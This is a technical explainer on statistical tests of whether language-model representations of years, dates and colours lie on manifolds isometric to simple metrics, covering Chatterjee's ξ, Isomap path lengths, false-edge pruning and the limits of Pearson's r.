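This insensitivity is useful at longer range. Gurnee and colleagues found "ringing" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where similarity falls with distance and later rises again, but this need not lower ξ much in a large sample. Chatterjee gave an example of such a pattern in yeast. He used ξ and four rival methods to look for genes whose activity depends on time, among 4,381 genes measured at 23 points in time. ξ picked out 215 genes that the other four methods all missed, and most of these clearly oscillated with the cell cycle.

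The coefficient is also asymmetric, since Y can be a function of X without X being a function of Y. If distances are evenly spread and similarity falls in a straight line and then rises back to its starting level, ξ from distance to similarity is 1 in a large random sample. ξ from similarity to distance is only 0.25, because each similarity occurs at two distances. The hypothesis is that distance determines similarity, so distance must be the sorting variable.

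Swapping the variables by mistake can change the result completely. Chatterjee computed ξ for 700 measurements of sweet peas that Francis Galton collected in 1875, each giving the mean diameter of the peas from a mother plant and from its daughter. Pearson's correlation, which measures linear relation, is about 0.35. ξ is 0.11 when daughter size is treated as a function of mother size, but 0.92 when mother size is treated as a function of daughter size. The second value is high because each recorded daughter size occurs with only one mother size, while each mother size occurs with many daughter sizes. For example, all 46 daughters recorded at 13.77 had mothers at 15, and all 37 at 13.92 had mothers at 17. Chatterjee suspects that this pattern comes from a quirk in how the data were collected or recorded. An accident of the data can also produce a value close to 1 in the direct test.

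The coefficient ξ depends only on the order of the distances and of the similarities. Squaring the distances keeps their order, so ξ is the same for d and d². It therefore cannot separate two candidate metrics that put all pairs in the same order. For example, |x − y| and √|x − y| are both metrics on the number line. If the vectors move along a circle at constant speed, the two give the same ξ, but only |x − y| satisfies the second hypothesis. With √|x − y|, the squared distance is |x − y|, so the curve starts out flat and g′(0) is 0. Here too, the difference is visible only in the plot near zero. By contrast, taking logarithms of the years before subtracting them can change ξ, because it changes which pairs are closest.

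### What other coefficients would miss

*Pearson's correlation* is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. It reaches 1 or −1 only if all the points lie on a straight line, so its magnitude is below 1 when g is curved, even without noise. It can also change if distance is rescaled nonlinearly. For example, if similarity is exactly 1 − d²/2 and distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation is −1 with d² and −0.97 with d.

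*Spearman's correlation* is Pearson's correlation computed on the ranks. *Kendall's correlation* is the proportion of pairs of observations in which both variables change in the same direction, minus the proportion in which they change in opposite directions. Walz, Eberl and Gneiting explain in *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2026) that neither coefficient changes under strictly increasing transformations of the variables. Both can therefore detect a relationship that keeps falling, whatever the shape of its curve, but can miss one that falls and then rises.

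The name *distance correlation* is confusing here, because it refers to gaps between data points rather than distances between concepts. In Chatterjee's description, one lists the gaps |Xᵢ − Xⱼ| between all observations of the first variable and the gaps |Yᵢ − Yⱼ| for the second. One then subtracts the average of each row and column, adds back the overall average, and takes Pearson's correlation between the two tables. Here each observation is already a pair of years, so |Xᵢ − Xⱼ| is the difference between two year gaps. Distance correlation detects dependence of nearly any shape, but it isn't necessarily high when one variable is a function of the other. Lecture slides by Tengyao Wang describe the relationship it captures as "isometric" and the one ξ captures as "y = f(x)". For two numerical variables, an isometry up to scale is a straight line.

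The table below compares the coefficients on the two earlier patterns, using the ranks as data. The last column gives the limit each coefficient approaches as the number of pairs grows.

| Coefficient | Relation with the highest value | Steady fall, n = 6 | Fall and rise, n = 6 | Fall and rise, large n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | straight line | −1 | −0.257 | 0 |
| Spearman | steady rise or fall | −1 | −0.257 | 0 |
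| Kendall | steady rise or fall | −1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Distance correlation | straight line | 1 | 0.392 | 0.25 |
| Chatterjee's ξ | any function | 0.571 | 0.229 | 1 |

The classical coefficients can also overstate a dependence. Chatterjee simulated 200 points in two round clouds, centred at (0, 0) and (5, 5). Knowing x tells us which cloud a point belongs to and nothing more about y. Pearson's correlation for such clouds is about 0.86 in a large sample, while ξ was 0.48 in his simulation. The same could happen in the direct test if a model only separated near pairs from far ones, with similarity unrelated to distance within each group. A high Pearson or Spearman correlation would then suggest a much finer dependence than the model has.

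### Criticisms

Most of the criticism concerns the use of ξ to test whether two variables are independent. The *power* of such a test is the probability that it detects a dependence when one exists. In Chatterjee's simulations with 100 observations, ξ had more power than the other tests for W-shaped and wave-like relations, and less for linear and circular ones.

Shi, Drton and Han (2020) proved in *On the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation* that the weakness is severe for *local alternatives*, which are dependences that weaken as the sample grows. They compared ξ with three older rank statistics, including Hoeffding's D. In one simulation, they mixed a small share of each of two independent normal variables into the other, and shrank the share in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grew. With 500 observations, the ξ test detected the dependence in 10% of runs and the older tests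 in about 95%. With 10,000 observations, the older tests still detected it in 95% of runs, but the ξ test did so in 4.5%, about the same as its false-alarm rate of 5%.

Bickel (2022), in *Measures of independence and functional dependence*, traces ξ's low power to its use of neighbouring ranks. Each jump compares two adjacent observations, so a faint trend across the whole range hardly affects any single jump. Chatterjee's survey cites a calculation by Auddy, Deb and Nandy showing that the faintest dependence ξ can detect shrinks like n^(−1/4), rather than the usual n^(−1/2). For 10,000 observations, these factors are 0.1 and 0.01. Lin and Han (2021), in *On boosting the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation*, recover most of the lost power by comparing each observation with many of its right-hand neighbours instead of one. Their version takes longer to compute, but it estimates the same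 population quantity as long as the number of neighbours grows more slowly than n.

Chatterjee had answered this objection in advance. The original paper reports the low power for smooth relations and calls it a concern only in small samples. It also states that the main purpose of ξ is "to provide a measure of the strength of the relationship", and not to test independence. The survey accepts the later proofs and describes the low power as a deficiency. This defence fits the direct test well, since the question there is how closely similarity follows distance, and a faint dependence would not support the hypothesis anyway. A low ξ is still poor evidence that distance is irrelevant. For two normal variables with Pearson correlation ρ, a formula in Limbach (2026), in *Dependence functions based on Chatterjee's rank correlation*, gives

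ξ = (3/π) arcsin((1 + ρ²)/2) − 1/2

A correlation of 0.3 thus corresponds to a ξ of only 0.05, and even a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to 0.58.

There is also a second objection to ξ as a measure of strength. *On the lack of weak continuity of Chatterjee's correlation coefficient* (Bücher and Dette, 2024) shows that distributions arbitrarily close to independence can have any value of ξ from 0 to 1. One such distribution comes from drawing the diagonal of a square, cutting the square into thin vertical strips and shuffling them. With enough strips, the pieces of the diagonal look like an even scatter of points, but each x still has exactly one y, so ξ is 1. If a share α of the points comes from the shuffled diagonal and the rest from a truly even scatter, ξ is α².

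Bücher and Dette conclude that the coefficient is "intrinsically hard to interpret". They also prove that if a 95% confidence interval is valid for all continuous distributions and its end points vary continuously with the data, then at least 90% of the time it contains every value from the true ξ up to 1. A useful margin of error therefore requires an assumption that rules out functions as irregular as the shuffled diagonal.

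The direct test partly builds in such an assumption, because the second hypothesis requires g to be smooth at short range. Repeated distances also help. Ninety-nine pairs of years are exactly one year apart, and if their similarities differ, no function of distance can fit them all. Nearly every pair of hues has its own distance, so the researcher has to rely on smoothness there.

Limbach raises the more practical problem that very different patterns can have the same ξ. He gives three examples where ξ is 0.25. The first is an ordinary elliptical cloud with a Pearson correlation of 0.64. In the second, a third of the points lie exactly on a curve and the rest scatter to one side of it. In the third, each point lies on one of two lines, chosen at random. To tell these patterns apart, Limbach computes the probability that two independent draws of y at the same x are exactly equal. This probability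 is 0 for the cloud, 0.2 for the partial curve and 0.5 for the two lines.

In a language model, dots scattered evenly around one curve suggest noise in the representations, or other features that the researcher failed to remove. Two separate bands suggest that the candidate metric is systematically wrong. For instance, a ten-year gap early in the century might correspond to a different similarity than a ten-year gap late in the century. Colouring the dots by period would show which pairs form each band.

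## Testing path lengths along the manifold

Modell and colleagues propose a direct test of the second hypothesis and an indirect test that checks a prediction of the path-length theorem. If path lengths along the representation manifold are a fixed multiple of distances between the concept's values, plotting path length against distance should give a straight line through the origin, with slope √(−2g′(0)).

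Researchers have only a sample of vectors on or near the manifold, so they must estimate the path lengths. A smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, so they can add up straight-line distances between close neighbours:

1. Join each vector to its K nearest neighbours. The usual rule joins two vectors if either is among the K nearest of the other.
2. Give each edge of this graph a weight equal to the straight-line distance between its ends.
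3. Choose the smallest K for which the graph is connected, so that some route links every pair of vectors.
4. Find the length of the shortest route between each pair.
5. Plot these lengths against the candidate metric and compute Pearson's correlation r.

For the years in GPT-2 small, Modell and colleagues needed K = 10 to connect the graph.

The weights in step 2 are essential. If there is one vector per year, in order along a curve, and each is joined only to the next, counting edges instead of adding their lengths would make the distance from 1900 to 1950 equal to 50 whatever the shape of the curve, so the test would always succeed. *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs* examines more generally which distance the shortest routes approach under different weights.

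### A semicircle and a false edge

If 11 points are spaced equally from one end of a semicircle of radius 1 to the other, neighbouring points are 18 degrees apart, and the straight line between them has length 2 sin 9° = 0.313. Joining each point only to the next gives a path of length 3.129 between the ends. The semicircle itself has length π, or 3.142, and the straight line between its ends has length 2.

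A larger K lets the route skip intermediate points. With K = 2, each end point also connects to the point two steps away, and the estimate drops slightly, to 3.113. With K = 4, it is 2.969. With K = 10, every point connects to every other, and the estimate is 2. This is the reason for choosing the smallest possible K.

Cutting corners causes small errors, but an edge between two distant parts of the manifold can cause a very large one. An arc of 300 degrees on the same circle has a length of 5.24, but its ends are only 1 apart in a straight line. If the graph joins them, the end-to-end estimate falls from 5.24 to 1. The false edge also shortens the estimate for any other two points more than 3.12 apart along the arc. With many evenly spaced points, about 16% of all pairs are affected.

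Choosing the smallest connected graph doesn't always prevent this. Suppose the sample has no points in a 70-degree stretch in the middle of the arc. The straight line across this gap has length 1.15, which is more than the distance between the two ends of the arc. If we join all points within some radius and increase the radius until the graph is connected, the false edge between the ends appears before the edge across the gap. The two points on either side of the gap are 1.22 apart along the arc, but if the rest of the arc is densely sampled, their estimated distance is about 4.85, because the path between them goes the other way round, through the false edge.

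### What the Isomap literature proves

The graph comes from Isomap, a method that Joshua Tenenbaum, Vin de Silva and John Langford introduced in 2000 for drawing low-dimensional maps of curved data. Isomap computes the same shortest routes and then arranges the points in a few dimensions so that their straight-line distances match the route lengths, but the indirect test uses only the routes.

Mira Bernstein and colleagues proved at the time that the routes approximate true path lengths. Trosset and Büyükbaş (2020), in *Rehabilitating Isomap*, restated the proof for graphs that join all points within a straight-line distance ε. Their theorem uses two properties of the manifold. The minimum radius of curvature, r₀, is the radius of the tightest bend in its shortest paths. The minimum branch separation, s₀, is the largest number such that two points less than s₀ apart in a straight line are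 never more than πr₀ apart along the manifold. Suppose that every point of the manifold has a sample point within path length δ, and that for some λ between 0 and 1

ε < s₀,  ε < (2/π) r₀ √(24λ)  and  δ < λε/4

Then every estimated path length is between 1 − λ and 1 + λ times the true one.

The upper limit holds because a route through the graph can closely follow the true shortest path. Cutting that path into pieces slightly shorter than ε and moving each cut to the nearest sample point lengthens each piece by at most 2δ, which is small compared with ε. The lower limit depends on how much shorter a straight edge can be than the arc it replaces. If an arc of length ℓ, with ℓ at most πr₀, bends no more tightly than a circle of radius r₀, its ends are at least 2r₀ sin(ℓ/2r₀) apart. The second condition keeps the edges short enough that this distance is at least (1 − λ)ℓ.

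The condition ε < s₀ rules out false edges. For the 300-degree arc, s₀ is 1, which is exactly the distance between its ends.

In *Unconstrained and Curvature-Constrained Shortest-Path Distances and their Approximation* (2017), Arias-Castro and Le Gouic prove the upper and lower limits separately. The upper limit requires only a compact set and a dense enough sample, not smoothness, so overestimates come from sparse sampling, while underestimates come from bends and false edges. *Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration* (2018) gives a convergence rate for manifolds that can be flattened onto a convex region without stretching. For n points drawn uniformly at random from a curve of this kind, with the best choice of radius, the relative error shrinks at least as fast as (log n)/n.

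Trosset and Büyükbaş showed that Isomap's path lengths converge even on manifolds that are not convex in this sense, so loops such as hues and dates need not be excluded. Convexity matters only for recovering the original coordinates, although many researchers had believed that Isomap required it.

However, the guarantees are weak for small samples. On the unit semicircle, the theorem requires about 64 points to guarantee an error below 10% and about 2,000 to guarantee one below 1%, even though 11 points gave an error of 0.4%. For the earlier example of 100 years evenly spaced along a curve of length 9.9, no choice of ε guarantees an error below 16%, though 100 years may well be enough in practice. Whiteley and colleagues warned that their use of Isomap was likely to perform poorly on small samples.

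A recent extension could remove part of the error. *Computing Fréchet Means on Unknown Submanifolds of Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) proves similar upper and lower bounds for data in a curved space, with edges weighted by distance within that space. For vectors of length one, this would mean weighting edges by angle instead of straight-line distance, which would make the estimate for the semicircle exact.

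### Noise and pruning

The theorem assumes that the sample lies exactly on the manifold. In practice, noise moves the vectors off it, which changes the lengths of edges and can create false ones.

In a high-dimensional space, random displacements are nearly perpendicular to the curve and to one another, so their squared lengths add to the squared length of each step. If noise moves every vector by 0.05, a step of length 0.1 becomes √(0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025) ≈ 0.122. The estimated path is then about 22% too long if the route still passes through every point.

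This inflation can also make a noisy curve look more evenly spaced than it is. Steps of 0.05 and 0.15 become 0.087 and 0.166, so their ratio falls from 3 to 1.9. This favours a candidate metric with equal steps.

False edges are the more serious problem. Modell and colleagues report that the graph is prone to short-circuits "causing enormous errors" and that researchers often have to remove edges by hand to get reasonable estimates. They list this as a limitation and call for more robust methods. Manual pruning also lets researchers influence the result. Someone who can see the plot against the candidate metric may remove edges that weaken the linear fit and keep equally doubtful ones that don't. A fair pruning rule would use only the vectors.

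One could remove all long edges, but false edges are not always longer than good ones. Saidi, Hickok and Blumberg (2024), in *Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature*, instead look at the neighbours of an edge's two ends. If the edge runs along the manifold, the two ends have many neighbours in common or close together. If it jumps between distant parts, it acts as a bottleneck, and routes between the two groups of neighbours must pass through it. Ollivier-Ricci curvature measures this difference:

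κ(x, y) = 1 − W(x, y)/d(x, y)

Here d is the graph distance between x and y, and W is the smallest average distance needed to move the neighbours of x onto those of y. When every edge has length 1, κ lies between −2 and 1, and it is strongly negative at bottlenecks.

Some good edges also have negative curvature, so Saidi and colleagues add a second step. They set aside all suspicious edges and measure the distance between each edge's ends in the remaining graph. With their settings, they delete an edge if this distance is more than about 13 times the connection radius, and otherwise restore it.

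They tried the method on ten noisy synthetic shapes. It removed every false edge on eight of them and, on average, at least 89% on the other two, without removing any good edges. Pruning by length did worse, even though they tuned its threshold separately for each shape. On a rolled-up sheet, it removed 40% of the false edges and 2.3% of the good ones, and on one oval curve it removed no false edges. *Sobolev–Ricci Curvature* (2026), which tests a related measure of curvature, also found that length alone does not reliably separate false edges from good ones.

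Saidi and colleagues also applied their method to gene-expression data and images of handwritten characters, but not to language models. Their proofs concern large samples with very little noise. A curve with a hundred noisy points may have too few edges to show a clear bottleneck. Researchers can also avoid the graph by fitting a smooth curve, or spline, through the values in order and measuring distances along it.

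### What Pearson's r leaves open

A high r is weak evidence that path lengths are proportional to the candidate metric, even if the path lengths are measured perfectly. The table gives r for several relations without noise. The last two rows assume many evenly spaced values.

| Relation between path length and candidate distance | r |
|---|---|
| Proportional | 1 |
| Proportional, plus a constant | 1 |
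| Steps alternate between 0.05 and 0.15, 100 values | 0.9999 |
| Path length is distance squared, distances spread uniformly | 0.968 |
| The arc that speeds up, φ(z) = (cos 0.5z², sin 0.5z²), z from 0 to 2 | 0.913 |
| 300-degree arc with a false edge between its ends | 0.852 |

The theorem predicts a line through the origin, but Pearson's r does not depend on the intercept, so it is also 1 for a line that starts well above the origin. The intercept could be positive if a sample contains several vectors for each year and noise keeps them apart, because path lengths would then be positive even when the gap in years is zero.

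The quadratic relation is far from proportional, since doubling the distance quadruples the path length. The correlation r is still high, because the rising half of a parabola is fairly close to a straight line. When distances are spread uniformly, as they are for evenly spaced values around a loop, such as dates, r is 0.968. For evenly spaced values on a line, short distances are more common than long ones, and r is 0.956.

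The alternating steps show a different weakness. Some neighbouring years are three times as far apart as others, which contradicts the hypothesis for plain years. But the short and long steps average out over longer stretches, so r stays close to 1. In the direct test, pairs one year apart would form two separate bands, revealing the problem.

When paths along an ordered curve visit each year in turn, the 99 distances between neighbouring years determine all 4,950 path lengths. The thousands of dots in the plot therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent measurements would.

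For the arc that speeds up, the average path length at each distance is exactly proportional to that distance, so the failure appears only in the scatter around the line. As in the direct test, colouring the dots by position would show where the scatter comes from. Dividing each path length by the candidate distance would also show whether the ratio stays the same from one end of the concept to the other.

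The slope is a further check, because r does not measure it. In the earlier example, where neighbouring years have a cosine similarity of 0.995, the slope should be 0.1 per year. A much lower slope would suggest that the graph has false edges or that K is too large. A matching slope is weaker evidence for the hypothesis, since the path lengths are computed from the same neighbouring vectors.

### Do token embeddings form a manifold?

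The indirect test assumes that path lengths between representations are meaningful. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) casts doubt on this for token embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before its first layer.

One test for a manifold counts how many other tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. On a manifold of dimension d, this number grows roughly like rᵈ when r is small, so doubling the radius doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. The slope of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r is the dimension, and it should stay constant up to a radius that depends on how tightly the manifold bends. A statistically significant change in slope is evidence against a smooth, gently curved manifold around that token.

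Robinson and colleagues also test a looser model, a *fiber bundle*, which allows extra dimensions at small scales. For example, a narrow strip looks two-dimensional close up and one-dimensional from further away. In this model, the slope can fall as the radius grows but cannot rise.

| Model | Tokens | Reject manifold | Reject fiber bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 |
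| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the manifold test. The significance threshold was also one in a thousand, so uncorrected tests would produce 32 to 50 false alarms per model, close to the observed counts. But according to the paper, its p-values account for multiple testing, and the smallest ones, between 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, would be very unlikely by chance even without a correction. A single genuine failure is enough to show that the whole vocabulary is not a smooth manifold.

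The estimated dimension also varies greatly between tokens, whereas a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. In Mistral 7B, the middle half of the small-scale estimates runs from 9 to 220. Robinson and colleagues chose the largest radius to test by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. They acknowledge that a manifold with tighter bends than they assumed could also produce rejections, and path lengths would be hard to measure in that case too. They conclude that geodesic distance between tokens can be "very unstable" and may not correspond to any distance in meaning.

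This finding is compatible with single features forming curves. Each of two crossing lines is a manifold, but together they are not, because four branches meet at the crossing point. The representations in Modell and colleagues' model should behave similarly. The representation of a text that mentions only a year can vary along one curve, while that of a text that mentions a year and a colour can vary along two, so the dimension of the whole collection changes from place to place.

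The theorem also covers spaces with forks, which aren't manifolds in the strict sense. Modell and colleagues also studied different vectors. To study the concept of years, they used layer 7 of GPT-2 small and isolated the feature with a sparse autoencoder before taking measurements.

Robinson and colleagues argue that later layers do not necessarily remove the irregularities. They prove that irregularities in the space of all token sequences generally persist into the model's output when the dimension of the token space and the length of the text meet certain conditions. They estimate that Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B meet these conditions. This result again concerns all possible texts, not the subset of directions that represents one concept.

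The finding is more relevant to researchers who don't isolate the feature first. Several of the irregular tokens, such as "monitor" and "affect", have more than one meaning or grammatical role. The list for Pythia 6.9B also includes "1990", whose neighbourhood in the full vocabulary contains all nearby tokens, not just other years. A graph built from such raw vectors could give unreliable path lengths even if the years themselves lie along a smooth curve.

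## What the tests found for years, dates and colours

Modell and colleagues ran both tests on three concepts. Years passed only after the researchers replaced the plain number of years with a logarithmic distance. Dates of the year passed with the ordinary circular distance, although similarity stopped following distance for dates far apart. The evidence for colours was weaker. All three results depend on how the researchers prepared the vectors.

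### Preparing the vectors

The vectors for years come from an earlier search by Engels and colleagues for circular features in GPT-2 small. The search used sparse autoencoders that Joseph Bloom had trained on every layer of the model. At layer 7, one group of dictionary elements responded to the years of the twentieth century. Engels and colleagues rebuilt each token's vector from this group alone and ignored tokens that activated none of its elements. Modell and colleagues kept the tokens for 1900 to 1999 and scaled each rebuilt vector to length one.

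Engels and colleagues found that the rebuilt vectors varied most along an "intensity" direction, so the overall shape was closer to a cone than to a circle. Scaling each vector to length 1 removes this variation in intensity.

For dates and colours, Modell and colleagues used OpenAI's large text-embedding model. The date inputs were "1st January", "2nd January" and so on. The colour inputs were sentences that named an object's colour and then asked what colour the object was. The colour names, each paired with a colour code, came from a 2010 survey by Randall Munroe, author of the webcomic XKCD. The researchers removed colours with saturation below 0.4 or brightness above 0.8, names that did not obviously refer to a colour (such as fruits and gemstones), and some other outliers.

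Modell and colleagues had no autoencoder to isolate the date or the colour in these embeddings, so they used principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and the researcher keeps the first few. It normally begins by subtracting the average vector from every vector. They skipped that step, which makes the components *uncentred*. Subtracting the average would have changed the angles between the vectors, which the direct test measures. With only two vectors, for example, subtracting their average leaves two opposite vectors with cosine −1, however similar the originals were. Uncentred components also reproduce the table of inner products as closely as possible for a given number of dimensions.

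The years needed no such projection for the tests, because the group of dictionary elements already spans only a few dimensions.

### Years

Modell and colleagues first checked the order of the years. They ranked the vectors by path length from the average vector for 1900, using the neighbour graph with K = 10, and compared this ranking with the calendar. Kendall's correlation was 0.97, which means that about 98.5% of pairs were in the right order, and Spearman's was above 0.99.

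This result also rules out a false edge in the graph between 1900 and 1999, which would have placed the 1990s among the years closest to 1900. Such an edge was a risk because the years had looked like a circle in the two-dimensional plots by Engels and colleagues. They actually form an open curve that bends through several dimensions. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives curves of this kind from how often words occur together in text.

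When Modell and colleagues plotted path length along the curve against the number of years between two dates, the points did not fall on a straight line. A gap late in the century covered a longer stretch of the curve than an equal gap early in the century. The match between years and vectors was therefore close to a homeomorphism, but not an isometry for the metric |x − y|.

They then tried a different metric on the same years:

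d(x, y) = |log(2019 − x) − log(2019 − y)|

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, so 2019 − x is the number of years from x to the release. A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the metric depends on how many times further back one year is than the other. For example, 1999, 1979 and 1939 were 20, 40 and 80 years before 2019, so 1979 is equally far from 1999 and 1939 under this metric.

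| Pair of years | Years apart | Logarithmic distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 and 1910 | 10 | 0.088 |
| 1940 and 1950 | 10 | 0.135 |
| 1989 and 1999 | 10 | 0.405 |
| 1997 and 1999 | 2 | 0.095 |
| 1979 and 1999 | 20 | 0.693 |
| 1939 and 1979 | 40 | 0.693 |

Between 1900 and 1999, the last ten years cover 4.6 times as much distance as the first ten, and half of the total distance lies after 1970. The distance from 1997 to 1999 is slightly greater than the distance from 1900 to 1910.

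With this metric, similarity clearly fell as distance increased from zero. Over all pairs, ξ was 0.84, which means that when the pairs are sorted by distance, the similarities of neighbouring pairs differ by about 5 percentile points on average, compared with 33 if similarity were unrelated to distance. The path lengths followed a straight line, with r = 0.99. The correlations for order stayed the same, because taking the logarithm does not change the order of the years.

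The correlation of 0.99 is less decisive than it looks. Even if the path lengths followed the logarithmic metric exactly, their correlation with the plain number of years would be about 0.93, because both distances increase as two years move apart. The plot gives better evidence against plain years, because the departures from a line depend on the period.

### Dates

For dates, the candidate metric was the number of days between two dates, going the shorter way round the year. The embeddings lay roughly along a loop, and path length rose linearly with this distance (r = 0.97). As the previous section showed, the coefficient would be almost the same for points spaced evenly round a loop if path length grew with the square of the distance, so the straight line in the plot is better evidence of proportionality than the coefficient.

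Cosine similarity followed the metric at short range but not for dates far apart. This is consistent with the second hypothesis, which applies only to pairs closer than ε. A bent loop can easily produce such a result. One example is the loop (cos z, sin z, ½ cos 2z), with its vectors scaled to length one and the dates moving along it at constant speed from z = 0 on 1 January. This loop rises and dips twice a year. Path length is exactly proportional to the distance between dates, so r is 1. But pairs of dates half a year apart can have different cosine similarities, such as −0.6 for 1 January and 2 July and −1 for mid-February and mid-August.

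If a loop fits into three dimensions, similarity can depend on distance alone for every pair of points only if the loop is a circle. Modell and colleagues' three-dimensional plots of the dates show a bent loop, so we should expect some mismatch between similarity and distance for dates that are far apart.

### Colours

The colour embeddings also lay roughly along a loop, in the same order as the colour wheel (red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange). The candidate metric was the angle between two hues on that wheel, again going the shorter way round. Modell and colleagues call an isometry with this metric only "weakly plausible", whereas they call the one for dates plausible.

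One likely reason is that hue describes only part of a colour. A dark red and a bright red can have the same hue, so the distance between them is zero. Under the first hypothesis, both would then have the same vector, but a model that distinguishes them must represent them differently. Bhalla and colleagues found that colours in Llama 3.1 8B lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as a second dimension. If the embedding model has a similar arrangement, pairs with the same difference in hue will have different similarities depending on how light the colours are. In his later paper, Modell suggests a cylinder or a cube as the space of colours.

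Modell and colleagues take their result as a hint that the embedding model arranges colours by hue and not by wavelength or by amounts of red, green and blue (RGB). The loop is good evidence against wavelength, since red and violet are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. It is weaker evidence against RGB, because strongly saturated colours also form a loop in a cube with red, green and blue as its axes. They circle the cube's grey diagonal in the same order as on the colour wheel. The researchers had removed the weakly saturated colours, which left few points inside the loop. Separating the two explanations would require comparing hue distance with RGB distance on the same colours, including greyish ones.

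### A metric chosen after the first one failed

Modell and colleagues report that they changed the metric after distance in plain years did not fit. They then tested the new metric on the same vectors that had suggested it, which makes a good fit less surprising.

When a concept forms a single curve, some metric always fits the path lengths. For years, if s(x) is the length of the curve from 1900 to year x, then |s(x) − s(y)| is a metric that matches the path lengths exactly, whatever the curve's shape. A high r after a change of metric therefore shows only that a particular formula approximates s. This is still informative if the formula is simple and someone could have proposed it for other reasons.

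The direct test is harder to pass by adjusting the metric. Even with |s(x) − s(y)| as the distance, the curve may bend more tightly in some places. The straight line between two vectors is then shorter where the bend is tighter, so pairs at the same distance have different similarities. The ξ of 0.84 for years is therefore better evidence for the second hypothesis than the r of 0.99.

The logarithmic metric also requires choosing a reference year. Modell and colleagues used 2019, the year GPT-2 was released, instead of fitting the year to the data, which left them less room to adjust the metric to fit the results. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) also fixed the reference year, at 2025, when they tested a similar distance on twelve models. They argued that a fitted value would be hard to interpret because it would also reflect numerical and other properties of the years.

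But the fit is not specific to 2019. If we replace 2019 with 2029, the new distances between the years of the century correlate at 0.998 with the old ones, so path lengths that fit one metric well will also fit the other. The year the training data end would be as natural a choice as the release year.

A new model would provide a fairer test. If the reference year follows the model's release date, a model released in 2025 should stretch recent years slightly less. The decade from 1989 to 1999 should then be 3.9 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910, rather than 4.6 times. The difference is small, so detecting it would require accurate path lengths. Including the years after 2000 would make the difference larger.

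Researchers can also limit their choice of analyses in advance. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), a study of numbers and durations, registered a plan to look for periodic structure only if linear, logarithmic and power-law models fitted poorly, with R² below 0.20. All the fits had R² above 0.68, so the researchers did not run that analysis. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) compares five formulas, fixed beforehand, for the time horizons of tasks and plans, and also favours a logarithmic one.

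Modell and colleagues acknowledge that proposing metrics by hand is slow, and that a concept such as emotion may have no reasonable metric to start from. They mention learning the metric from the data as an unexplored alternative, but say it would have to remain interpretable. Otherwise, the distance |s(x) − s(y)| would work for any curve without explaining anything.

### Components kept and discarded

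A made-up example shows why text embeddings may fit a simple metric only after projection onto a few components. Suppose the kept components hold 70% of each embedding's squared length, and the discarded parts of any two dates are perpendicular. If two neighbouring dates have a cosine of 0.98 in the kept components, their full cosine is 0.7 × 0.98, or about 0.69. Similarity would then drop from 1 for identical dates to about 0.7 for neighbouring ones. No smooth function g that starts at 1 can drop so suddenly, so the full vectors would fail the direct test even if the kept parts passed.

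Modell and colleagues doubt that the discarded components are just noise that can be safely dropped, because they often show clear structure. Their best explanation is that similarity of meaning is much richer than the simple metrics they compare it with. The wording of the dates may also contribute. "1st January" shares a word with "1st February" but none with "31st December", although 31 December is the closer date. An embedding model that encodes the wording will place some dates close together for reasons unrelated to the season.

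The results for dates and colours therefore apply to a few directions in the embedding, not to the similarity that a search engine would compute from all 3,072 numbers. Modell and colleagues think the distances a model actually uses may be more complex and may not match any that people would recognise.

Researchers also choose how many components to keep. PCA ranks directions by how much the chosen inputs vary along them. In a list of 365 dates, the inputs differ mostly in the date, so the leading components will tend to show a loop if there is one. If a researcher picks the number of components that makes the loop follow the metric best, ξ and r will be too high. Reporting both coefficients for every number of components from two to about twenty would show how much the conclusion depends on this choice.

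Researchers who compare models with people face similar choices. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that which items look similar can change materially with the layer, with how the text is split into tokens, and with whether a category is represented by its name or by the average of its examples.

Centring can matter as much as the number of components. In *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States*, straight-line distances between prompts generally grew from layer to layer, for random tokens as well as meaningful text, mainly because the vectors became longer. Differences between topics became visible only with cosine distance after centring. Modell and colleagues had good reasons for leaving their components uncentred, but a centred analysis of the same dates could give different similarities.

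### Do sparse autoencoders recover whole manifolds?

The vectors for years do not require choosing components, but they depend on the group of dictionary elements that Engels and colleagues selected, and that group may miss part of the curve.

Bhalla and colleagues say that an autoencoder *captures* a manifold if some fixed group of its elements, no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold spans, rebuilds every point on it to within a small error. They prove that this is possible in principle. If k elements span the same space as the manifold, and the cosine between any two elements in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value, an ideal encoder that rebuilds the points accurately will capture the manifold. For a curve that spans three dimensions, the limit is 0.2.

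An autoencoder with more spare elements can instead *tile* the manifold, so that each element responds only to a stretch of it. Modell and colleagues had similarly conjectured that the pressure to use few elements at a time would make an autoencoder learn a series of elements that trace the curve. They also thought this could explain much of "feature splitting", in which an autoencoder divides one concept among several narrower elements.

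To see when each outcome occurs, Bhalla and colleagues mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a space of 128 dimensions and trained autoencoders on the mixtures. Capture worked best when an autoencoder used about four elements at a time. When it used fewer, unrelated groups of elements shared each shape, and when it used more, many redundant elements responded to each point.

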